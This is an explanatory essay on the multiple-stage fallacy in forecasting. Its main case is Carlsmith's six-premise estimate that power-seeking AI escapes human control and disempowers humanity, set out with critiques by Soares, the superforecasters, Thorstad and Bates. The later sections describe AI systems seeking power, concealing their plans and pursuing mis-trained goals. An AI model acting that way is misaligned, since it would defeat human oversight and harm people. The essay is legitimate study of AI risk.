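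Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had left out alternative routes to revival because he could find none that mattered. His main route was to scan the brain and run it as a simulation, and he gave physical revival of the frozen body less than 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated sceptic. He said that he wanted cryonics to work, that he had decided before building the model what probability would lead him to sign up, and that he would have done so if his estimate had been high enough.

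Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. In his first version, several catch-all categories of "other" failures had added up to 75%, and he later reduced that total. Yudkowsky still considered the revised list a trick of unpacking, the effect Tversky and Koehler described in support theory. Kaufman also agreed that it is hard to absorb a surprise one has only imagined, though he had tried. For example, he had reasoned that computers would probably be very cheap in any future able to simulate a brain.

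A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why this might not be enough. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen successfully and staying frozen. If that happened, it would probably be for a reason that also made revival more likely, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Adjusting some 30 estimates for every explanation of this kind is daunting. Kaufman's instructions to himself were correct, but a reader can't tell from the list how well he followed them.

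Kaufman defended the method in general by pointing to businesses that use it to estimate how many website visitors will become customers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 visitors put something in their basket and 20 of those 100 pay. Multiplying the two rates, 10% and 20%, gives 2%, the share of visitors who buy. The second rate is already conditional on the first step because the business measures it only among visitors who completed that step, whereas a forecaster judging a single nomination has no such group to count.

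Another commenter quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments. The participant recalled that the top forecasters used stages "all the time" and that nobody seemed to think the practice inaccurate. This is some evidence that skilled people can multiply the probabilities of stages without going badly wrong, but it is a second-hand recollection, not a comparison of forecasts made with and without stages.

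Several commenters disliked the name "multiple-stage fallacy." One wrote that it blurs the difference between using stages and making mistakes with them, so critics can dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it.

The chain rule is an elementary law of probability, and neither it nor the existence of the three errors is in dispute. A critic who uses the label still has to say which stage has the wrong probability, or which one the outcome doesn't need. So do the critics who later made the same charge against Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe.

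One commenter objected that overconfidence is a much more common problem than excessive caution, but caution about each stage in a chain can produce overconfidence about the whole. Silver gave Trump a seemingly modest 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which together implied a more than 98% chance that Trump would lose.

### What one failed forecast can prove

Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, so Trump's victory doesn't refute Silver's forecast by itself, but it does count in favour of people who gave Trump better odds. Someone who said 10% gave the actual result five times the probability that Silver did, so a reader who trusted both equally beforehand should now favour the 10% forecast by five to one.

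That comparison tests Silver's number, not his method. He could have reached 2% by conditioning badly, or by conditioning carefully on a mistaken theory of party elites. He could also have reasoned well and been unlucky, though he rejected that excuse himself. Moreover, Yudkowsky chose the example after the forecast had started to look bad. If fifty independent forecasts each correctly gave an outsider a 2% chance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one outsider won, and critics would probably remember that forecast.

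The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence about the method, because it tests the later stages separately. The test is imperfect because the bettors knew how convincingly Trump had passed the first four stages, while Silver's 25% also had to cover cases in which he barely passed them. The market price was also unstable. Political Wire (2016) quotes Silver as saying that the betting exchange Betfair had Trump at 56% on 1 April, down from about 70% the week before.

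Silver thought those prices made little sense. Bettors also gave a 63% chance that the convention would need more than one ballot. Even if Trump were certain to win a convention that ended on the first ballot, he would need a 30% chance of winning a longer one for his overall chance to reach 56%. But 56% is more than twice 25%, so Silver's figures for the last two stages were probably too low.

To show that multiplying stages generally produces probabilities that are too low, researchers would need many such forecasts and a count of how often the events happened. Kaufman asked for more examples in 2016. Yudkowsky's post had only two, and nobody yet knows the outcome of the one about cryonics.

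### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion had already argued about a similar multiplication. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga, himself a Christian, criticised attempts to establish Christian doctrine from historical evidence. Anyone making such a case has to argue that God exists and then add premises to reach conclusions such as the resurrection of Jesus. The resurrection, understood as an act of God, can't be more probable than God's existence, and every uncertain premise lowers the probability of the conclusion further. Five premises at 80% each would leave 33%. Plantinga called this the principle of dwindling probabilities.

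Timothy McGrew replied in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004) that Plantinga had misunderstood how the historical argument works. Plantinga's calculation started with the probability that God exists, estimated without the historical evidence. But evidence for the resurrection is also evidence that God exists, so it should raise the first probability in the chain as well as the last.

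Suppose someone initially gives God's existence a probability of 40% and the resurrection 4%. They then learn of historical evidence that is 50 times as likely if the resurrection happened as if it did not. Their probability for the resurrection rises to 68%, and for God's existence to 80%. The resurrection is still less probable than God's existence, as it must be, but it is now well above the original 40%. A sceptic would dispute the invented factor of 50, but that is a dispute about the strength of the evidence, which can't be settled by counting premises.

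McGrew's objection resembles the first of Yudkowsky's three errors, a failure to condition on everything relevant. Silver's probabilities for the later stages needed to reflect Trump's earlier successes, whereas Plantinga's probability for his first premise needed to reflect evidence that entered the argument later. Richard Swinburne, whose book *Revelation* was one of Plantinga's targets, accepts in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* that the case has to begin with arguments for God's existence. His defence also relies on historical evidence added later, so it too concerns the first error. The second error would arise if a doctrine could be true even though an intermediate premise was false, because the product of the probabilities would then be only a minimum for the doctrine's probability. Neither McGrew nor Swinburne needs to show that Plantinga's individual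 figures were too moderate, so neither reply depends on the third error.

In 2006, Plantinga answered McGrew in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities*, and Timothy and Lydia McGrew responded in the same issue with *On the historical argument*. Thomas Crisp later tried to revive a version of Plantinga's principle. *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018) objects that Crisp tried to judge a concrete historical argument without weighing the particular evidence for it.

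## Joe Carlsmith's six premises for AI catastrophe

In 2021 critics made the same charge against a far more careful estimate than Silver's. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will escape human control and permanently take power from humanity by 2070, causing an existential catastrophe. He split this outcome into six premises and gave each a credence, or subjective probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

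The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI systems that are "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands the world accurately enough to work out what it would gain from power over humans.

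| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
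| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% when he released the report in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new credences for the premises. Moderate changes to two premises are enough to double the product, such as raising both 40% credences to 57%.

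The incentives premise is narrower than its label suggests. Carlsmith gives it 80%, and the remaining 20% mostly covers futures in which other kinds of AI, such as collections of specialised systems, do the valuable work. Critics have mocked the 80% by reading it as the chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents, which would be absurdly low. He gives disempowerment 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human power. He thought the world might still respond effectively at that point, but was far from certain that it would.

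### Carlsmith's own caveats

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and discussed all three of its components. He accepted that catastrophe doesn't require every premise. For example, a company could deploy a dangerous system by accident, or researchers could build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He therefore called the product of his six credences a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two to it. The product is a lower bound only if the credences are right, since one inflated credence could push it above the true risk.

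In the discussion beneath *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), he wrote that the missing scenarios made up no more than about half of the risk. If so, a product of 5% implies a total risk of at most about 10%.

Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises to check whether the number of premises had affected his answer. He gave 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to an existential catastrophe following from these, and the product is 4.6%. This is close to the 5.1% he got from six premises, but the agreement is only weak evidence that the number didn't matter, because he deliberately made the two sets of credences consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises.

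Carlsmith also warned that using fewer premises can hide how many separate things a catastrophe requires, and that people already tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. He argued that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do have many requirements.

Carlsmith had little confidence in the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying six numbers makes the result this sensitive, since an average credence of 32% gives 0.1% and an average of 86% gives 40%. He also had more general doubts, because the scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discussed it with already worried about it.

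### Is 5% too confident?

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI safety, objected in the same discussion that a 5% chance of catastrophe means a 95% chance of no catastrophe. That seemed far too confident to him, and catastrophe looked like the default outcome. He asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate above 5% if the present evidence did not.

Carlsmith replied with the case of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of 100 predictions. Bob's next prediction may be correct, and the world might look exactly the same beforehand even if it is, but it is still reasonable to doubt him. Carlsmith also listed evidence that would shift his own view, such as a consensus among experts as well established as climate scientists, or a record of people correctly predicting catastrophes of this kind decades ahead.

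The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought Bensinger was wrong to treat forecasts of 5% and 95% as equally bold. Most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them never happen, so a forecaster needs an argument for taking this one seriously. The argument holds only if humans can build such an AI, decide to build it, and fail to stop it from taking over, despite their obvious interest in stopping it.

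Christiano added an exception for cases where people are competently trying to achieve something. How hard and how well they are trying then affects every stage, so a forecaster should estimate that common cause directly. Forecasters who multiply stages without noticing it will keep forecasting less accurately than those who estimate it.

Another participant, Gregory Lewis, defended breaking forecasts into stages, based on his own forecasting experience, in which the longest chain he had evaluated had four stages. He suggested that in geopolitics people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border clash, and that going through the intermediate steps corrects this. He added that listing several plausible routes to an outcome can make it seem too likely. Whether his experience applies to AI depends on whether people overestimate the chance of AI catastrophe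 as he thinks they overestimate the chance of war, which is disputed.

### Soares's objection to the number of stages

The most detailed criticism of the method came from Nate Soares, one of the twelve reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he praised the report but called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. Soares argued that forecasters who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will give each about 50%, which multiplies to about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Three stages give 12.5%, and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, 4.4%, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the format.

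The match is not strong evidence, because the range from 1.6% to 12.5% is wide and a sound estimate could easily fall inside it. Carlsmith's credences were also not all close to 50%, since he gave 80% to incentives and 95% to catastrophe. But the objection identifies a real pressure on anyone who wants to appear moderate. An answer of 5% requires a typical credence of 61% with six stages, but only 37% with three.

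Soares tested the effect on himself. For the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that the six-premise version would give him a lower answer, and it did. His quick estimates were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy, and thought the true probability was higher than either figure.

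Rounding could account for much of this drop. Soares chose his six numbers to the nearest 5%, so the highest value he could give without claiming certainty was 95%. Each premise he doubted at all lowered his overall probability by at least a twentieth. This matters little for someone whose answer is 5%, but a lot for someone who thinks catastrophe very likely, because the difference between 95% and 99% compounds at each stage.

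He suggested a test for whether a forecaster has conditioned enough on the earlier stages. Someone who supposes that those stages have happened as described should conclude that whoever named them in advance probably had some real insight, and should therefore give the later stages probabilities so high that dividing them further would hardly lower the product. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer who raised the multiple-stage fallacy, gave credences that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. Some of that gap could come from catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

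### Which side gets the conjunctions

Carlsmith's appendix also restates the argument as reasons to expect things to be fine. APS systems may not be feasible, there may be no strong incentive to build them, alignment may not be so difficult, and so on. This version gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Soares objected that this was no check on the number of stages, because any one of the reasons is enough for survival. Giving 50% to each of six such reasons produces a 98% chance of survival, or the same 1.6% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith explained that he had meant the positive wording to address a different problem, people's tendency to think it virtuous to give any claim a low probability.

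Soares argues that a better check is to write survival as a conjunction too. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take it seriously and competently work on it (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers were not his own estimates, but they look as moderate as Carlsmith's and lead to the opposite conclusion.

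The two answers can't both be right, because the probabilities of survival and catastrophe should add up to 100%, and 22.5% and 5% add up to only 27.5%. The other 72.5% belongs to futures that neither list describes, in which humanity survives without meeting all three of Soares's conditions or is lost without all six of Carlsmith's premises. A forecaster who writes only one list will probably assign all of that probability to the opposite outcome, but writing both shows how much is unaccounted for.

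Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but questioned whether survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose survival is certain if all three conditions hold and 50% likely otherwise. The overall chance of survival is then 61%, not 22.5%. The result depends far more on whether the conditions are necessary than on the three probabilities.

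Eli Lifland, whose later work on AI timelines appears at the start of this reference, made a related complaint in his review. He thought Carlsmith should have focused on what it would take to reach a safe situation, because looking only at how catastrophe happens makes people underrate the danger of having many developers. Lifland's own credences multiplied to 30%.

### Shared drivers as premises

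Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some arguments really are more conjunctive than others. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should break the prediction into parts and multiply the probabilities. A good breakdown identifies exactly as much conjunctiveness as the argument has. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for his own argument, which needs advanced AI to arrive, alignment to be a real problem, and humanity to fail to solve it.

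He agreed that one underlying fact can make several premises true together, and proposed making that fact a premise. If Trump's chance of winning the nomination depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster in 2015 should have estimated the probability that he was, and then his chance of winning in each case.

Several of Carlsmith's premises may depend on a common factor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies will handle AI badly. If they do, the probabilities of alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment are 60%, 80% and 60%. If they don't, the probabilities are 20%, 50% and 20%. Averaging the two cases gives Carlsmith's credences of 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to 10.4%. But the chance that all three premises are true is 28.8% in the bad case and 2% in the good one, which averages to 15.4%. With his other three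 credences unchanged, the risk of catastrophe is 7.6% instead of 5.1%.

This doesn't show that Carlsmith should have said 7.6%, because he meant his credences to be conditional, and if he conditioned them properly they already include the effect. A separate premise lets readers see the common cause and argue about its probability, instead of trusting that Carlsmith allowed for it.

He named three candidates: a fast or concentrated takeoff in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how society responds, and Eliezer Yudkowsky being broadly right about AI. The last is a different kind of driver from the others. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious causal connection to when advanced AI arrives, but if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one of them, people would have more reason to trust him about the other.

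Soares also argued that few AI systems would be capable enough to cause $1 trillion of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about raising his 40% credence in disempowerment to reflect a stronger link with high-impact failures.

They still disagreed about how people would react to a serious accident that wasn't a full disaster. Soares expected society to fail to learn from it, as he thought it had failed to learn from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Better arithmetic can't settle this question, which affects the premises about both high-impact failures and disempowerment.

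### What the superforecasters estimated

Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for superforecasters to review his report. They first worked alone, in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

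| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2022 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

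By 2023 the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Their probabilities for these three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. They were far less worried about high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe, for which their probabilities multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. A single overall estimate would have hidden where they disagreed, which is a good argument for estimating in stages even if one doesn't trust the product of the probabilities.

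These low figures are not examples of Soares's 1 in 2ⁿ. Six credences of 50% would have given 1.6%, and the superforecasters' product was about an eighth of that. It was low because they gave 5% to disempowerment, which only forecasters willing to use extreme probabilities could do.

### Why the medians don't multiply to the overall figure

In 2023 the overall estimate was 1%, about five times the 0.2% product of the medians. In 2022 the gap ran the other way, and the product was three times the overall estimate. The multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting a forecast into stages makes the answer too low, could therefore explain only the 2023 gap.

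Medians can behave like this even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge three premises, and each gives 90% to a different premise and 10% to the other two. Each forecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.9%, so the median of their products is also 0.9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 0.1%. If each forecaster instead gives 10% to a different premise and 90% to the other two, each forecaster's product is 8.1%, but the medians multiply to about 73%. Taking the median for each premise separately ignores which probabilities came from the same person.

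To find out whether the stages biased individuals, researchers need to compare the product of each person's stage probabilities with that person's direct estimate. The survey described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly and, if so, in which direction.

Carlsmith published the individual figures from 2022 with the results, and they suggest that the answer varied greatly between forecasters. About a dozen of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall estimate that matched the product of their six credences. Many of them may have just multiplied the credences, in which case their overall estimates were not an independent check. One superforecaster gave credences that multiply to 0.007% but an overall estimate of 5%, about 700 times higher. Another gave credences that multiply to 0.4%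 but an overall estimate of 15%. Only one gave an overall estimate clearly lower than the product, at 12% compared with 16%.

Most of the large differences are therefore in the direction Soares would predict, but there are very few of them, and they have other possible explanations. Both forecasters with large gaps gave 10% or less to the premise that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. When they gave an overall figure, they may have meant something different by "existential catastrophe" or counted catastrophes that the premises exclude.

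Answers to the catastrophe premise depend partly on values. The superforecasters' median was 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. He thought this disagreement was substantially about philosophy and ethics, on which he had less reason to defer to them. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would make the product of their medians 0.5%.

The superforecasters' answers made Carlsmith somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he did not move far towards them or publish a new estimate. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight to give their record on questions about the distant future. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his.

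### Correlated answers across the premises

If people's general outlook influences every credence they give, their credences for different premises should be correlated. In 2023 one commentator checked this for the reviewers Carlsmith had listed, whose overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The credences for most pairs of premises were positively correlated. For example, reviewers who thought alignment difficulty was likely also tended to think disempowerment was likely, even though they were supposed to assume alignment difficulty when estimating disempowerment.

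The commentator attributed this to people's reliance on a few broad beliefs. For example, someone who expects AI capabilities to advance in sudden jumps has a reason to think both that alignment will be hard and that a takeover would succeed. As with Silver's later stages, supposing that a premise holds may not change such beliefs.

The data are too weak to establish this, and the commentator warned readers to put almost no trust in them. Only about a dozen reviewers gave estimates, and the correlation for every pair of premises uses the same people's answers, so the correlations are not independent evidence. Soares had combined several premises into two estimates of 95%, which the commentator spread over five premises. This guaranteed that all five of his answers would be high.

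The rank correlation between people's estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment is about 0.8 among the ten reviewers who gave separate answers for both, but only about 0.2 among the 20 superforecasters who did. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares only the order of people's answers, so a few extreme numbers can't dominate it. The reviewers included some of the best-known pessimists and sceptics in the debate, so their stronger correlation may reflect who was asked.

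Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that anyone had conditioned badly, because two people can disagree about alignment and also disagree, for separate reasons, about how well governments respond to accidents. If a forecaster's estimate for disempowerment hardly changed when they were asked to suppose that alignment had proved difficult, that would be evidence of bad conditioning. Nobody asked the reviewers for estimates with and without that assumption.

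### The argument from logical induction

The commentator also offered a mathematical argument. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it works out which are true. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a simple procedure produces an endless list of statements that are consistent with what a reasoner accepts. The reasoner takes the first n statements as true and then judges the next one. As n grows, the probability it assigns to the next one approaches 100%, even if the statements are logically unconnected. The reasoner learns to trust the procedure without understanding why it works. Investors do something similar if they bet against the market on three unrelated shares, lose each time, and hesitate before trying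 a fourth.

On this view, someone who doubts AI catastrophe should let what happens with each of Carlsmith's premises inform their estimates of the later ones. If timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty have all turned out as the pessimists expected, the doubter should trust the pessimists more about disempowerment, even without understanding their reasons. This explains well why conditional probabilities ought to rise, and it fits Soares's point about trusting whoever named the stages.

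But the theorem describes the limit of a very long list, and doesn't establish how much to trust a source after three correct statements. It also applies to both sides. A pessimist who works through Soares's conditions for survival, supposing that each has held, should come to trust the optimists for the same reason.

### One claim behind two premises

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimate of 0.00002% was the lowest exact figure among the reviewers, returns to the premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He takes them from a 2025 book chapter in which Carlsmith restated the argument, and leaves out the instruction to assume the earlier premises when judging each one. This doesn't affect his criticism, but anyone multiplying probabilities for his version has to restore the instruction.

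His target is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Leading arguments for two of the premises rely on it. It supports the premise of high-impact failures because misaligned systems would seek power, and the premise of alignment difficulty because it is hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help achieve. In this report's terms, it is a common cause, and if it fails, both premises lose much of their support.

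Thorstad argues that the thesis has to be very strong to support this argument. Even if power is useful for many goals, most agents may not pursue it, and those that do may not pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Supporters point to cases in which training has produced the wrong goals. In one, a system that researchers rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many of these systems were very simple, and that language models understand what people want much better. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research,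 it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a system that intended to seek power would have reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that such a system would be unlikely to announce its plans. His point about simple systems is stronger, since failures in small games may not indicate how far the goals of a much more capable system would go wrong.

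Thorstad also examines a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They considered all the ways of reassigning a set of rewards among the possible outcomes, and proved that in certain environments at least as many of these assignments favour keeping options open as favour shutting down. He answers that we can learn little about which assignments training will produce by counting the possible ones. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person more likely to harm her.

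Someone who multiplies the premises' probabilities should count a doubt about instrumental convergence only once. Suppose a reader gives the strong version of the thesis a 50% chance, and thinks that alignment difficulty and high-impact failures are both nearly certain if it is true and nearly impossible if it is false. The chance that both premises hold is then about 50%. A reader who gave each premise 50% and multiplied would get 25%, because they would have counted the same doubt twice.

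Thorstad's own credences from his earlier review don't obviously make this mistake. He gave alignment difficulty only 0.1%, but he gave high-impact failures 30% on the assumption that alignment is difficult. His very low total comes mainly from two judgements, not from the number of stages. Alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5% multiply to 0.0005%, so anyone who thinks his estimate is far too low has to dispute those two figures.

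## A simulation with uncertain inputs: the 1.6% estimate

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a single probability, although he was unsure of most of them. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates gave each stage a range of probabilities and simulated their product. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

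The essay was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead of the fund gave a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and go extinct or drastically curtail its future, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. He offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure to 7% or 35%. FTX soon went bankrupt, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. Bates later won a $25,000 third prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, though Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

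### The stages and the survey

Bates searched two online forums for arguments that split AI catastrophe into explicit stages with probabilities. There were eleven, one by Carlsmith and ten by his reviewers, and they all used the same stages. To adapt these stages to the contest, Bates dropped the premise about timelines, because the contest assumed that AGI would arrive, and added a stage to exclude cases in which people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. Bates then surveyed 42 readers of the EA Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

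| Stage, assuming the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets situations that let it cause a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 57.0% |
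| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

The self-described experts gave similar answers except on disempowerment, where their average was 75.9%. Their product was 29.6%.

### The method's origin in the Fermi paradox

Bates took the simulation method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Researchers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Researchers usually enter one best guess for each factor.

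Sandberg and colleagues used an invented example to show how misleading this can be. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a star, and each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations on that estimate, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because a few draws with very large numbers make up for the many draws with almost none.

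They then applied this to published estimates by picking one value at random for each factor in the Drake equation, multiplying the values, and repeating this many times. The mean number of civilisations was 53 million and the median was 100, but the expected number was below one in 30% of cases, so an empty galaxy should not surprise us much.

Bates did the same with the survey. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage and multiplied the six answers, so a single run could combine answers from six people. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

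The 1.6% estimate is the geometric mean of the odds in these runs, converted back into a probability. Each run's probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of all n odds. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the same probabilities was 9.65%.

### What uncertainty does to a product

A two-stage example shows why these averages differ. Suppose each stage is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, the product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two stages' average probabilities of 50%. If the stages are always both 10% or both 90%, the product is equally likely to be 1% or 81%, and the mean rises to 41%.

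The general formula for two uncertain quantities X and Y is:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

Here E is the mean and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. In the example, E[X]E[Y] is 0.25. When the stages move together, the covariance is 0.16, so the mean of the product is 0.41. Independent uncertainty about the stages, however wide, therefore leaves the mean of the product unchanged, while positive correlation raises it.

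With six independent stages of this kind, the product has a mean of 1.6% but a median of only 0.07%. If all six stages move together, the mean rises to 27%.

Bates argued that low and high answers don't cancel out in a product. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth stage at 100% leaves that unchanged. This explains why most runs come out low, but it doesn't lower the mean, because the rarer runs with no low answers produce much larger results.

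In the EA Forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a commenter pointed out that the mean could be calculated without a simulation, since it should equal the product of the arithmetic means for the six stages. Bates calculated that product as 9.74% and attributed the small difference from the simulated mean of 9.65% to missing survey answers.

The apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore has little to do with adding uncertainty. Bates had averaged the answers for each stage with the geometric mean of odds, which tends to pull an average towards the nearer extreme, 0% or 100%. This raised the averages for the stages, most of which were above 50%, and lowered the average for the products, most of which were close to zero. With arithmetic means throughout, the estimate is about 9.7% both before and after the simulation. Bates admitted that multiplying the averages in the table, instead of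 averaging each person's product, was "a tiny bit naughty", but defended it as what everyone else had been doing.

### Which average should guide a decision

Beckstead had defined the contest's probabilities as fair betting odds, at which he would be equally willing to bet for or against. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation used coins to show that this definition requires the arithmetic mean. Coin A is fair, coin B is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, and you win only if both land heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. At 25%, a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to refuse it.

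Another commenter found that the 1.6% estimate is inconsistent with the distribution it summarises. Bates's figures give a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. That alone contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

The Fermi paradox doesn't support using a lower average either. The mean number of civilisations was misleading there because the question was whether the galaxy is empty, and a few enormous values can raise the mean without making an empty galaxy much less likely. Sandberg and colleagues instead take the chance of an empty galaxy for each possible number and average those chances arithmetically (in practice they use a close shortcut). Each of Bates's runs already gives the chance of the event in question, so the corresponding step is to average the runs arithmetically.

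Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts from different people, and that the contest allowed other conceptions of probability. But Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and thought any single figure hides the important information. If the risk is either very low or very high, the best policy may differ from the best policy for a medium risk.

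Bates illustrates this with an estate agent who tells you that your new house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, and all others have a 1% chance. You should find out who wired your house before deciding what to do, because you might sell or rewire one of Smith's houses but do almost nothing about any other.

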